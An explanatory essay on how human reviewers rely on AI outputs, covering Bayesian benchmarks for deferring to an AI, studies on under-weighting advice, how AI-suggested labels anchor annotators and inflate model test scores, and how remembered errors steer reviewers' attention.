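Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine pieces of evidence, and in simple cases it yields a benchmark for reliance. Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely in advance, and the reviewer and the AI make their errors independently. They disagree when exactly one of them is right. If the reviewer is right 70% of the time and the AI 85%:

- only the AI is right in 0.85 × 0.30 = 25.5% of cases
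- only the reviewer is right in 0.15 × 0.70 = 10.5% of cases

The AI is therefore right in 25.5 of every 36 disagreements, or about 71%. If it is right only 60% of the time on that kind of case, the two figures become 18% and 28%, and it is right in about 39% of disagreements. In general, for an AI with accuracy *a* and a reviewer with accuracy *r*, the share is

*a*(1 − *r*) ÷ [*a*(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *a*)]

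This is more than half whenever *a* is greater than *r*, so under these assumptions the reviewer should always side with whichever is more accurate, the AI or themselves. If neither accuracy varied between cases, the reviewer of a more accurate AI should never overrule it, and the review would achieve nothing. Review is useful only because accuracy does vary, and the reviewer can sometimes recognize the cases where they are more accurate than the AI.

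Average accuracy is the wrong figure for deciding when to follow an AI. An AI that is right 85% of the time overall might be right 91% of the time on four fifths of cases and 60% on the other fifth. A reviewer who is right 70% of the time on both groups should follow the AI on the first group and overrule it on the second, which gives an accuracy of 87%. A reviewer who knows only the average would follow the AI everywhere and score 85%. In the second group, that reviewer would side with the AI in every disagreement and be wrong in 61% of them, but the errors would come from missing information, not bias.

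The reviewer's accuracy also varies. An annotator who has found the right row in the table and checked the unit may be 99% sure of the figure. If that confidence is justified, an AI that is 85% accurate is right in only about 5% of the cases where the two disagree.

In the second experiment, people working alone were right 62% of the time. Assuming independent errors, someone who believed the AI was 85% accurate should have expected it to be right in 78% of disagreements. At its true accuracy of 60%, it would be right in 48% of them, so most of the damage came from the false 85% figure.

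Errors are often not independent, because the reviewer and the AI may both misread the same blurred image. When errors overlap in this way and the two disagree, the more accurate one is even more likely to be right. If the reviewer is right 70% of the time and the AI 85%, independent errors would make both wrong in 4.5% of cases. If both are wrong in 10% instead, the reviewer alone is wrong in 20% of cases and the AI alone in 5%, so the AI is right in 80% of disagreements rather than 71%. Agreement becomes less reliable, because the two are right in 87% of the cases where they agree, compared with 93% if their errors were independent. For the AI that is right only 60% of the time, if both are wrong in 20% of cases rather than 12%, the AI is right in 33% of disagreements rather than 39%.

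### Evidence that people give advice too little weight

Numerical estimates have a similar benchmark. If two estimates have independent errors and neither tends to be too high or too low, the best weight for each is inversely proportional to the square of its typical error. Two equally good estimates get a weight of 0.5 each. If the AI's typical error is half the reviewer's, the AI's estimate should get a weight of 0.8.

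People usually give advice less weight than their own judgment. Studies typically report an average weight of advice of about 0.3. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 results from 17,296 participants and found an average of 0.39. The average was 0.32 for advisers whose description suggested poor advice, 0.37 for those with neutral descriptions, and 0.48, still slightly less than equal weight, for those whose description suggested good advice.

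These averages need careful interpretation. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* explains that an average of 0.3 can come from a mix of people who keep their own answer and people who adopt the adviser's. Cutting off negative scores at zero also raises the average.

*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes one proposed explanation for why people give advice too little weight, which is that they anchor on their own first estimate. Anchoring can therefore make someone rely too little on an AI if they have already committed to an answer. Another explanation is that people know their own reasons but not the adviser's. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* suggests that such caution may be sensible outside the laboratory, where trusting the wrong person can have serious consequences.

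Lack of information doesn't seem to fully explain why people give good advice too little weight. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 89 people judged the direction of moving dots with help from seven artificial advisers. They saw the correct answer after every trial, and in the second experiment they also saw figures for their own and the adviser's accuracy. Participants relied more on better advisers, and in the first experiment their accuracy rose from 42% to 51%. But they still gave their own judgment too much weight compared with the best possible use of the advice, which the researchers calculated for each trial. The loss was largest with the best advisers.

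Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) directly compared an AI with a familiar tool in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*. They asked 372 Danish primary care physicians to estimate the probability of a urinary tract infection in six invented patients, before and after a test result. The result came from a dipstick, the standard quick urine test, for some physicians and from a hypothetical AI tool for others. Both groups read that the test was positive in 80% of patients with an infection and negative in 60% of those without. A physician who initially puts the probability of infection at 50% should therefore raise it to 67% after a positive result and lower it to 25% after a negative one, with either tool.

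The physicians changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result and by 41% less than that after an AI result. In most cases, 34% of those with the AI tool barely changed their estimates, compared with 7% of those with the dipstick. In a regression where a weight of 1 means following Bayes' rule, the physicians gave dipstick results weights of 1.07 when positive and 1.12 when negative, and AI results weights of 0.87 when positive and 0.55 when negative.

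Collins's objection also applies in reverse. The physicians had never used the tool and had only the researchers' word for its accuracy, so a skeptic had some reason to discount it. Those who ignored it were more likely to mention distrust or a lack of transparency. But physicians who did use the AI responded to its positive results as strongly as to a positive dipstick and gave its negative results too little weight, a difference that general distrust doesn't explain. After a negative result, physicians with the AI were 15 percentage points less likely than those with the dipstick to drop a planned antibiotic prescription. Huang and colleagues think the physicians did not realize that a negative result was the stronger evidence, although a fear of missing an infection might produce a similar pattern.

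The same physicians could also give evidence too much weight. In three further cases, they saw an AI result and a dipstick result together. Some had read that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, so the dipstick result added nothing new. These physicians changed their estimates as much as those who had read that the two results were separate. In one comparison, antibiotic prescriptions nearly doubled when a positive dipstick accompanied a positive AI result that already included it. Like Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists, the physicians treated overlapping evidence as independent.

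Reviewers can also make a good answer worse by adjusting it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people were more willing to use an algorithm's forecasts if they could modify them, and that they performed better as a result. Collins reanalyzed the data for those who chose the algorithm. Their changes made no difference on average when they could shift each forecast by a limited amount, but increased the error when they could replace ten of the forecasts. Collins therefore thinks the usual problem is that the AI's answer has too little influence.

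### Combined performance of people and AI

If he is right, people working with a good AI should often do worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this with 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but fell 0.23 short of the better of people alone and AI alone. The combination fell 0.54 short of the AI where the AI was better, but beat people alone by 0.46 where people were better.

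Two tasks from one of the experiments show when following the AI is an error and when it is sound. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. People would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer, so their changes must have introduced more errors than they removed. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, people alone 81%, and people with the AI 90%, which they could not have reached by always following the AI or always ignoring it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

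The shortfall may depend on which studies are included. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the oversight of AI, notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. But an update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), found the same pattern in an almost entirely new set of experiments, all with generative AI. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination fell 0.35 standard deviations short of the person or the AI, whichever did better alone. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so individual entries may contain errors.

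Most of these experiments also gave people little chance to learn when the AI was reliable, and without that knowledge they can hardly judge when to rely on it. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers as they went along. Results tended to be better in those conditions, by 0.34 standard deviations, but the interval (−0.01 to 0.69) includes zero. The difference was larger, at 0.60, when the AI also explained its answers. No study had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could be responsible.

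### Anchoring as a saving of effort

Bayes' rule doesn't account for the time and effort that thinking takes. Some psychologists argue that anchoring is "resource-rational", meaning that it makes good use of limited time and attention. On this view, people stop adjusting their estimate away from the anchor once the expected gain in accuracy is no longer worth the effort. Collins gives the example of a buyer who values a four-bedroom house by starting from the price of the three-bedroom house next door.

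Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment fits this theory, since more time weakened the AI's influence, but Röseler and colleagues' four studies of time pressure do not. Even if the theory is wrong about how anchoring works, its argument about effort applies to review. Suppose a full check takes two minutes and catches 60% of errors. If 5% of outputs are wrong, catching each error takes about 67 minutes of work. If 40% are wrong, it takes about 8 minutes. At the 5% rate, accepting most outputs after a quick look may be sensible for spelling, though not for drug doses. The reviewer also does the checking while someone else usually suffers the consequences of an error, so saving effort may be rational for the reviewer but bad for the patient.

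### A test for biased reliance

Reliance on an AI is biased if it stays the same when the AI's reliability varies from case to case, or if it persists when the anchor carries no information. Unvarying reliance counts as bias only if the reviewer had some way of knowing that reliability differed, such as past results or the AI's stated confidence. If the reviewer had no way of knowing, the decision may still be wrong, but because of the information they received rather than bias.

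For the AI that is right on 91% of one kind of case and 60% of another, an auditor would count, for each kind, how often reviewers side with it when its answer differs from theirs. Reviewers who are right 70% of the time and know both figures should side with it far more often on the first kind. If they do so 80% of the time on both, they rely on it too little for the first and too much for the second, and the overall figure of 80% would hide this. The workers in Rastogi and colleagues' study did better, accepting about 90% of the unaltered predictions but only a third to a half of the reversed ones, so they were not following the AI blindly.

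To test the second condition, an organization could show reviewers a random number before they make an estimate and see whether their estimates move toward it. The reviewers must know the number is random, because if they think the AI produced it, they have a reason to move toward it, and the organization can't tell bias from reasonable but misplaced trust.

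## What pre-filled labels do to training and test data

Pre-filled labels are labels that an AI system proposes and a person confirms or changes. They appeal to developers because checking a label looks quicker than producing one. But when an annotator accepts a faulty label, the error enters a dataset that developers may use to train and score many models, whereas an error in an AI draft that a physician sends reaches one patient. Researchers have tested anchoring on pre-filled labels directly, with crowdworkers and experts.

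### From a suggestion to ground truth

The process has four steps:

1. A model proposes a label for each item.
2. Annotators see the proposal and confirm or change it.
3. Developers combine the annotators' answers, often by majority vote, and treat the result as ground truth.
4. They train a model on these labels or score one against them, sometimes the same model that made the proposals.

Anchoring enters at the second step and affects the steps that follow. Slides for an American Association for Public Opinion Research course (AAPOR, 2026) give an example based on the emissions task that Beck and colleagues used. The company's table lists 533, but the AI suggests 523. If the annotator overlooks the wrong digit, 523 becomes the ground truth. A model trained on that label learns from a wrong example. If the label is used for testing, a model that correctly reads 533 loses a point and the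 model that suggested 523 gains one.

The undercorrection rate *u* and the overcorrection rate *o* determine how much this distorts a test. If the proposing model is wrong on a share *p* of items, and annotators properly repair the errors they reject, its measured accuracy on the reviewed labels is

(1 − *p*)(1 − *o*) + *pu*

Suppose a model pre-fills the labels and is wrong on 20% of items, and annotators accept 40% of its errors and change 2% of its correct labels to wrong ones. The model is 80% accurate but scores 86.4% against the reviewed labels. Only 90.4% of those labels are correct, so a perfect model would score 90.4%. A second model that is right on 85% of items, with errors unrelated to the first model's, would score about 77%, almost ten points below the less accurate first model.

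The review still raised the share of correct labels from 80% to 90.4%, so the same dataset can be useful for training but misleading as a test set.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Dietz (2026) warns that an AI's errors can pass through human labels into AI judges, which are models that grade other models' output. Developers also use human labels to train or calibrate these judges. If the annotators accepted an AI's errors, the judge learns those errors and applies them to everything it grades. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), which discusses AI in education, uses the term "circular validation" for checking one AI's output with another. Human annotators are supposed to prevent this, but they do so only when they judge the item for themselves.

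### Why agreement stops being evidence of quality

Developers often check labels by measuring how often annotators agree. This makes sense when people work independently, because two people who misread an item will often misread it in different ways. But if both have seen the same suggested label, they may agree because of it.

Suppose annotators answer a yes/no question correctly 80% of the time. Two of them working independently will agree on 68% of items (both right on 64%, both wrong on 4%). If they see suggestions that are also right 80% of the time, and each annotator accepts the suggestion on 70% of items and judges the rest alone, each is still right 80% of the time, but they now agree on about 84% of items. The majority vote of five such annotators is right on only 82% of items, down from 94% without suggestions, because they often make the same mistakes, whereas independent errors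 tend to cancel out.

Beck and colleagues point out that several earlier studies praising pre-filled labels measured quality by agreement. They also cite research in which errors were more systematic with pre-filled labels and more random without them. Adding annotators helps with random errors, but five people who have seen the same wrong label provide much less evidence than five who have not.

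### Labels for conversations about the pandemic

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the effect of pre-filled labels on subjective labeling. They used group conversations held in New York City in 2022 about help during the pandemic and decisions about vaccination. Community workers had drawn up 20 labels, including "Family & Friends" for people who mentioned relatives or friends as a factor in their decisions. Five crowdworkers labeled each of 200 quotes, and a label counted as ground truth if at least three chose it.

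A control group saw no suggestions. Three other groups saw labels from GPT-4, an OpenAI model:

- in a line of text after the quote, headed "Suggested tags"
- in the same line, with the heading naming AI as the source
- as highlighted answers in the form itself

Another group saw suggestions from Llama 3.1, Meta's open model. Two more groups worked on 200 quotes from conversations in Boston, and one of them saw GPT-4's suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues report 350 annotators in the conference abstract and 410 in the full text. Seven groups with five annotators for each of 200 quotes make 7,000 annotations, which would take 350 people at 20 quotes each. The higher number probably includes people who took over unfinished tasks.

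The researchers calculated what share of GPT-4's labels the annotators also chose:

| Annotators who chose GPT-4's label | No suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions. The 38% in the last row comes from highlighted answers, so annotators were most likely to choose a label unanimously when it needed no extra click. At least three of the five annotators chose 65% of Llama's suggested labels, and all five chose 30%.

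Carelessness doesn't seem to explain these results. The researchers mixed in questions with clear answers to test whether people understood the task, and about 12% of the responses to those questions were wrong, with no significant difference between the groups. Annotators who saw suggestions also felt more confident and thought they understood the task better.

The suggestions did not save time. Annotators in the control group averaged 54 seconds per quote, compared with 66 seconds for those with highlighted answers and 78 or 79 for those with a line of text. The groups with suggestions also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may account for the difference.

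### How the model's score rose

Schroeder and colleagues then scored the models with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's labels that match the ground truth, and recall is the share of ground-truth labels that the model found.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high, so a model can't do well by applying a label to everything or to almost nothing. Suppose a model applies a label to 20 quotes, annotators working alone apply it to 30, and 12 quotes are on both lists. Precision is 12/20, recall is 12/30, and F1 is 0.48. Now suppose the annotators see the model's suggestions first. They add the label to six suggested quotes they would have left out, and drop it from eight that the model did not suggest. The ground truth then has 28 quotes, 18 of them shared with the model, and F1 rises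 to 0.75 even though the model's output hasn't changed.

The actual increase was similar. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions as text. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when its suggestions had influenced the labels. GPT-4's F1 on the label for trust and relationships with community organizations rose from 0.28 to 0.82.

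The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show about New Yorkers. Unaided annotators found four quotes in which people based their decision on data. With GPT-4's suggestions shown as text, annotators found 19, making this reason as common as wanting to get back to normal. GPT-4 had applied the label only 12 times, according to the paper's appendix. Either the counts are inconsistent, or seeing the label on some quotes made annotators more likely to use it on others.

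Models that label generously can inflate such counts. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), which describes a method for labeling historical documents, cites research in which language models found most of the items that should have been labeled but also labeled many that should not. GPT-4 applied the 20 labels 458 times, compared with 334 for the unaided majority.

These results show that the suggestions changed the annotators' labels, but not whether the new labels were worse. The unaided labels were only a majority vote of five crowdworkers, and agreement on this task was low to moderate in a preliminary test. The two models' agreement with each other doesn't tell us either. Llama scored 0.62 when the researchers treated GPT-4's labels as the truth, which is higher than either model's score against unaided people. It is also about what we would expect if both models' true score were 0.79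 and their errors were unrelated (0.79 × 0.79 ≈ 0.62). But language models often share errors, which would make them agree more than that, so the 0.79 is probably somewhat inflated. A better check would be to score each model on the labels shaped by the other, but Schroeder and colleagues report each model's score only on the labels shaped by its own suggestions.

### An earlier experiment with policy experts

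Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers may be easier to influence than specialists. But *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) had already found a similar pattern among four policy experts who analyzed interviews about AI policy in India.

In the first stage, the experts listed the topics in the interviews. Two received a list of 22 topics from GPT-4 and settled on 12, mostly by merging or removing topics. The two who worked without GPT-4 settled on 27. All four then agreed on a final list of 20, five of which were not on GPT-4's list. One of the five was policing and surveillance, which the experts firmly defended although it took up little of the interviews.

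In the second stage, each expert assigned topics to the paragraphs of two interviews, using GPT-4's suggestions for only one of them. With suggestions, average agreement with GPT-4 rose from 0.44 to 0.72 on Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement. GPT-4's precision against the experts' labels rose from 44% to 71%, and its recall from 58% to 80%. Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts also worked much faster with suggestions, at 225 words a minute instead of 96. Agreement with GPT-4 was higher with suggestions for every expert and every interview, but four people and four interviews are too few to establish the size of the effect.

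### Effort, first impressions and attitudes to AI

The emissions figures in Beck and colleagues' experiment had right answers, so it is easier to see when annotators let errors through. Each participant checked ten tables. The AI's first three suggestions were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half.

This made no meaningful difference to how they handled the other seven tables. Beck and colleagues suggest that the annotators either already had firm opinions about AI or judged each table afresh. Some may also have missed the early errors and so had no reason to trust the AI less.

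Annotators' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than any other characteristic the researchers measured. A week before the task, 1,230 of the annotators had answered six questions about AI and automation in what appeared to be an unrelated survey. Those with more negative views accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall, although they rejected more correct ones. The pattern held after the researchers accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent, but they did not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the skeptics could explain it. Annotators who had not taken the survey performed much like those with favorable views of AI. Beck and colleagues add that AI researchers probably like AI more than most people do, so they may miss errors when they check labels themselves.

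Beck and colleagues found that having to type in a correction made annotators accept more suggestions, both right and wrong, with little or no change in overall accuracy. In the abstract of the journal version, published in April 2026, they mention the extra accepted errors but don't mention any effect on accuracy.

Requiring reviewers to type a correction whenever they reject a suggestion would matter for a test set even if accuracy stayed the same. Accepting a wrong suggestion raises the measured score of the model that proposed it, and rejecting a correct one lowers it. A rule that leads reviewers to accept more wrong suggestions and reject fewer correct ones therefore inflates the model's score without improving the labels. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another supply the corrections, so that rejecting a suggestion takes no extra effort.

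Reviewers also catch some kinds of error more often than others. The annotators caught most of the simple slips but less than a third of the errors that took an understanding of the rules to spot. Labels that passed such a review would keep most of the model's misunderstandings, and a test based on them would count the same misunderstandings as correct in any other model. Developers could not easily find the bad labels by looking for hasty decisions, because annotators spent about as long on wrong suggestions (54 seconds) as on correct ones (55 seconds).

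The researchers couldn't include a group without suggestions, so we don't know whether the annotators would have made more or fewer errors on their own.

### The case for suggestions

People who label without help also make many mistakes. Dietz objects to having experts check AI proposals but is nearly as critical of leaving them to work alone, because they tire, judge inconsistently and miss important details. If annotators are noisy and the model is fairly good, their labels can become more accurate when they move toward its answer. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 are much weaker than current models, whose suggestions should be right more often.

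A model can also find what people overlook. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project to label what short texts in several languages reveal about the speaker, gives the example of an Italian remark that something "doesn't look vegetarian". The model correctly labeled the speaker as vegetarian after human annotators had missed it. The project kept this benefit and avoided anchoring the annotators by showing them the model's labels only after they had made their first judgment.

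In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (2023), annotators either corrected a program's grammatical analysis of sentences or started from scratch. Those who corrected the program were more consistent with each other, but their accuracy was about the same. Starting from scratch took about 1.7 times as long.

The results for translation are more favorable. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, had professional translators mark the errors in German translations and score each passage out of 100. Translators who started with an AI's marks ended with 1.63 marked errors per passage, compared with 0.45 for those who started with none. They also gave lower scores, averaging 77 instead of 82. They might have found real errors that the others missed, or accepted the AI's false alarms.

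Zouhar and colleagues planted obvious errors outside the AI's marks to test whether translators still read the unmarked text. Translators with the AI's help marked 71% of these errors, compared with 56% for those without it, but they were less likely to score the damaged passage below the original (76% against 86%). The planted errors were nonsense phrases, so these results don't show whether the translators would have noticed subtle errors. Where the AI had flagged nothing, the translators usually added nothing. Zouhar and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI finds most errors, but translators who trusted it too much would behave the same way.

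*MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that suggestions can improve labels. In this Google study, professional translators revised error marks that came from themselves, a colleague or an automatic system, without being told the source. They left about 48% of the automatic marks unchanged, compared with 62% to 67% of their colleagues' and 81% to 83% of their own, so they were not simply approving what they saw.

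The researchers compared the results with reference labels that translators had produced by revising human marks only, so no automatic marks went into the reference. In every comparison but one, which was a tie, translators who started from automatic marks came closer to this reference than translators who started from scratch. They also took 2% to 12% less time.

Some of the improvement might have appeared without any AI, because the translators who revised the automatic marks had already annotated the same passages once from scratch. Riley and colleagues found that translators who revised their own marks caught many errors they had missed the first time.

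They also planted false error marks on text in which no translator had found an error. Translators left 13% of these marks unchanged in Chinese-to-English translations and 25% in English-to-German. A few people accounted for much of this, including one who kept 79%. The median translator kept 9% in Chinese-to-English and 14% in English-to-German. Average results can therefore be good even when some annotators accept almost anything, and a developer would need to plant errors to find them.

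### A comparison with unaided labels

To test whether suggestions improve a particular dataset, developers would need to randomly assign annotators to label the same items with or without suggestions. They would then compare both sets of labels with a reference that the suggesting model had not influenced, such as the judgment of experts who had not seen its output. Schroeder and colleagues had an unaided group but no independent reference, while Beck and colleagues had such a reference and lacked an unaided group. Riley and colleagues had both, but this test would also have required translators who were new to the passages.

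Results should be reported separately for items where the suggested label was right and items where it was wrong. A model that is usually right can raise people's average accuracy while making them less accurate on the items it gets wrong, which are the items where correct labels matter most in a test set.

Subjective labels are harder to check because there may be no expert answer, but the majority label from a larger unaided panel could serve as the reference. Schroeder and colleagues had 15 people label 19 of the New York quotes before the main experiment. With a panel that size for all 200 quotes, they could have tested whether five people with suggestions came closer to its majority than five people without. The panel would average out random errors, but not a misunderstanding that most of its members shared. Where people legitimately disagree, matching the majority would also hide the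 disagreement, which researchers may want to know about.

For a test set, developers also need to know whether the labels favor the model that proposed them. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), a catalog of flaws in the use of language models as evaluators, recommends comparing the ranking of systems the labels produce with one based on manual evaluation. *ECCV Caption* (2022), a dataset for matching images with captions, uses different proposing models to build versions of the dataset and checks whether they rank the tested models in the same order. If each version favors its own proposer, the labels are biased even if annotators agree closely on them.

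Developers can measure this inflation by having people label a random sample without suggestions, then scoring the proposing model on both sets of labels for the same items. With 400 items, an accuracy near 80% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, which would be small enough to detect the increase from 80% to 86.4% in the earlier example, provided the unaided labels are reliable.

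## How remembered errors direct a reviewer's attention

A developer can measure how often a model errs from a sample of reliable labels, but a reviewer working through a queue of drafts seldom has that figure and has to rely on memory. Reviewers remember some errors better than others. Availability, the habit of judging frequency by how easily examples come to mind, could therefore affect both how carefully they check and what they check for.

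Psychologists have tested availability itself with words, names and causes of death. Researchers who study AI errors have mostly measured how much people trust or use a system after seeing it fail. Their results may fit availability, but they don't show that availability caused them.

### Letters and famous names

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, first showed that people can estimate, without searching their memory, how much they could recall. Participants had seven seconds to estimate how many flowers, Russian novelists or other items they could name in two minutes. Across 16 categories, the average estimates correlated at 0.93 with the numbers people actually named.

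To find out whether people use this sense to judge frequency, they asked 152 participants whether each of the letters K, L, N, R and V appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third position, but words are easier to think of by their first letter. Of the 152 participants, 105 chose the first position for most of the letters, and the median estimate was that a letter appeared there twice as often as in third position. In a variant of the experiment, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

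In another of their experiments, participants listened to a recording of 39 names, 19 of them very famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. When asked which sex had more names, 80 of 99 people wrongly chose the one with the famous names. Other participants tried to recall the list, and on average they remembered 12.3 of the 19 famous names but only 8.4 of the 20 others. A reviewer who has seen a few striking errors and many dull ones might likewise overestimate how common the striking ones are.

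### Ease of recall and amount recalled

These experiments do not identify the mechanism, as Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1990) point out in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*. People may have judged the famous names more numerous because those names came to mind easily, or because they remembered more of them. In the second case, availability would mean little more than that people base judgments on what they remember.

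To separate the two, Schwarz and colleagues asked 40 students to describe either 6 or 12 occasions on which they had behaved assertively, or unassertively, and then to rate their own assertiveness. Most people can think of six examples easily but struggle to reach 12. If the amount recalled matters, 12 examples of assertive behavior should make people feel more assertive than six. If ease matters, they should feel less assertive, because they had to struggle for the examples. The average ratings, on a ten-point scale, followed ease:

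| | Recalled assertive behavior | Recalled unassertive behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 6 examples | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| 12 examples | 5.2 | 6.2 |

The pattern narrowly missed statistical significance in this small group but reached it in a second experiment with 158 students.

Later research casts doubt on the role of ease. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, combined 263 studies and found a medium-sized effect, of which the feeling of ease explained a third to a half. They also estimated that journals' preference for positive results had inflated the effect by up to a third. *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (Replication Index, 2021), a reanalysis of their data, gave larger studies more weight and put the average effect near zero. It also examined 128 published tests, 83% of which were significant. From the spread of those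 results, it estimated that only about 8% of all tests run would have been significant, so many failures probably went unpublished.

Direct replications support the skeptics. Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer repeated the assertiveness experiment in 2021 with 661 people and found no effect. Ingendahl, Höhs and Pulm (2025), in *Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning*, studied how people come to like or dislike things they have seen paired with something pleasant or unpleasant. Asking people to recall more or fewer pairings changed how easy recall felt, but this did not affect their judgments. They also found stronger effects among people who happened to find recall easier, but that is only a correlation.

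The letter experiment has held up slightly better. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication, from 2016, as successful. But only 52% of its 3,088 participants chose the first position for most of the letters, compared with 69% in 1973. The bias was clearer, at about half a standard deviation, when people estimated how often each letter appeared in the two positions.

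It therefore seems safer to assume that reviewers are influenced by the errors they remember than to assume that they are influenced by how easily they remember them. For example, a manager who asks reviewers to list a dozen recent AI errors need not worry that the difficulty of completing the list will make errors seem rare.

### Dramatic risks and the news

People also seem to consider where their memories come from. A 1978 study reported that Americans overestimate dramatic causes of death, such as tornadoes and homicide, and underestimate less dramatic ones, such as diabetes. The study suggested that news coverage was responsible, and the finding became a standard example of availability.

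Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalyzed the original data along with replications from Germany and Switzerland. The media overrepresented dramatic deaths in all three countries, but people reliably overestimated the frequency of those deaths only in the original data. The combined data favored the conclusion that there was no such bias. When judging how common a cause of death was, people seemed to draw on cases among their family, friends and acquaintances rather than on the news.

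If reviewers do the same, a widely reported AI failure should affect their estimates less than one in their own office. However, Pachur studied causes of death, and people who know few others working with AI may have to rely mostly on the news.

### Two ways memory can affect a review

Remembered errors may affect how often reviewers think the AI is wrong, and therefore how carefully they check. A reviewer has good reason to read closely if they believe that one output in 20 is wrong, but may skim if they believe it is one in 1,000.

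Surveys show that people have beliefs about how often AI errs, but not where those beliefs come from. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Seventy percent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and about three quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they check its output at least some of the time. People who were very or extremely concerned about AI had 4.6 times the odds of believing that it often errs, compared with people who were not concerned. Users and non-users of AI did not differ significantly in this belief. If it came mainly from remembered errors, they probably would have differed, since users have had more chances to see errors. People also reported their own checking and may have overstated it.

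Memory may also affect which errors reviewers look for. Suppose a batch of AI-written reports contains 30 errors. Four are fabricated citations, which people remember and talk about, and 26 are dull unit mistakes, such as writing kilograms for tonnes. A reviewer catches 90% of the kind they look for and 20% of the other kind.

| The reviewer looks for | Citations caught | Unit mistakes caught | Total caught |
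|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citations | 3.6 of 4 | 5.2 of 26 | about 9 of 30 |
| Unit mistakes | 0.8 of 4 | 23.4 of 26 | about 24 of 30 |

The reviewer is equally skilled and careful in both rows, but undercorrection is about 71% in the first and 19% in the second. A fabricated citation may do more harm than a wrong unit, so the total is not the only consideration. With these numbers, looking for fabricated citations prevents more harm only if each one is more than 6.5 times as harmful as a wrong unit. The fact that citations come to mind first is not a good reason to think they are that harmful, though a reviewer might have other good reasons.

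The reviewer's own records can make the problem worse. Suppose the 30 errors are spread over 600 outputs, so 5% of outputs are wrong, and fabricated citations make up 13% of the errors. The reviewer who looks for citations records about nine errors, four of them citations. Judging by that record, only 1.5% of outputs are wrong and citations account for about 40% of the errors, so the reviewer has reason to check less and to keep looking for citations. An organization that writes its review guidelines from a log of caught errors would pass the same mistake on to new reviewers.

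The support for this second effect is indirect. The nearest evidence comes from experiments by the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman, which Tversky and Kahneman discuss. People without clinical training looked at patients' drawings alongside descriptions of their symptoms, and greatly overestimated how often suspicious patients had drawn peculiar eyes, a feature most people associate with suspicion. The belief survived even when the true relationship ran the other way, and it kept people from noticing real relationships. Tversky and Kahneman argue that when people strongly associate two things, they believe they have often seen them together. In the same way, reviewers who associate AI with invented sources might believe they have often seen it invent them, and overlook a pattern in the units.

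In a direct test, researchers would show two groups of reviewers the same numbers of citation and unit errors, but attach a memorable story to the citation errors for one group and to the unit errors for the other. They would ask the reviewers how common each kind of error had been, then count how many of each kind each group caught in a new batch.

### One error, early or late

*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing how a remembered error affects trust. Its 364 participants played either a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator protecting children. Each watched an AI classify 14 images. The AI made either no mistakes or one, which came first, last or at a random point. The mistake was always a false alarm. A separate group of 117 people had helped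 sort the false alarms into severe and mild ones. Participants then rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5.

Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild error came last. Everyone who saw an error had watched the AI get 13 of 14 images right, so anyone judging by accuracy alone would have trusted it equally in every case. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

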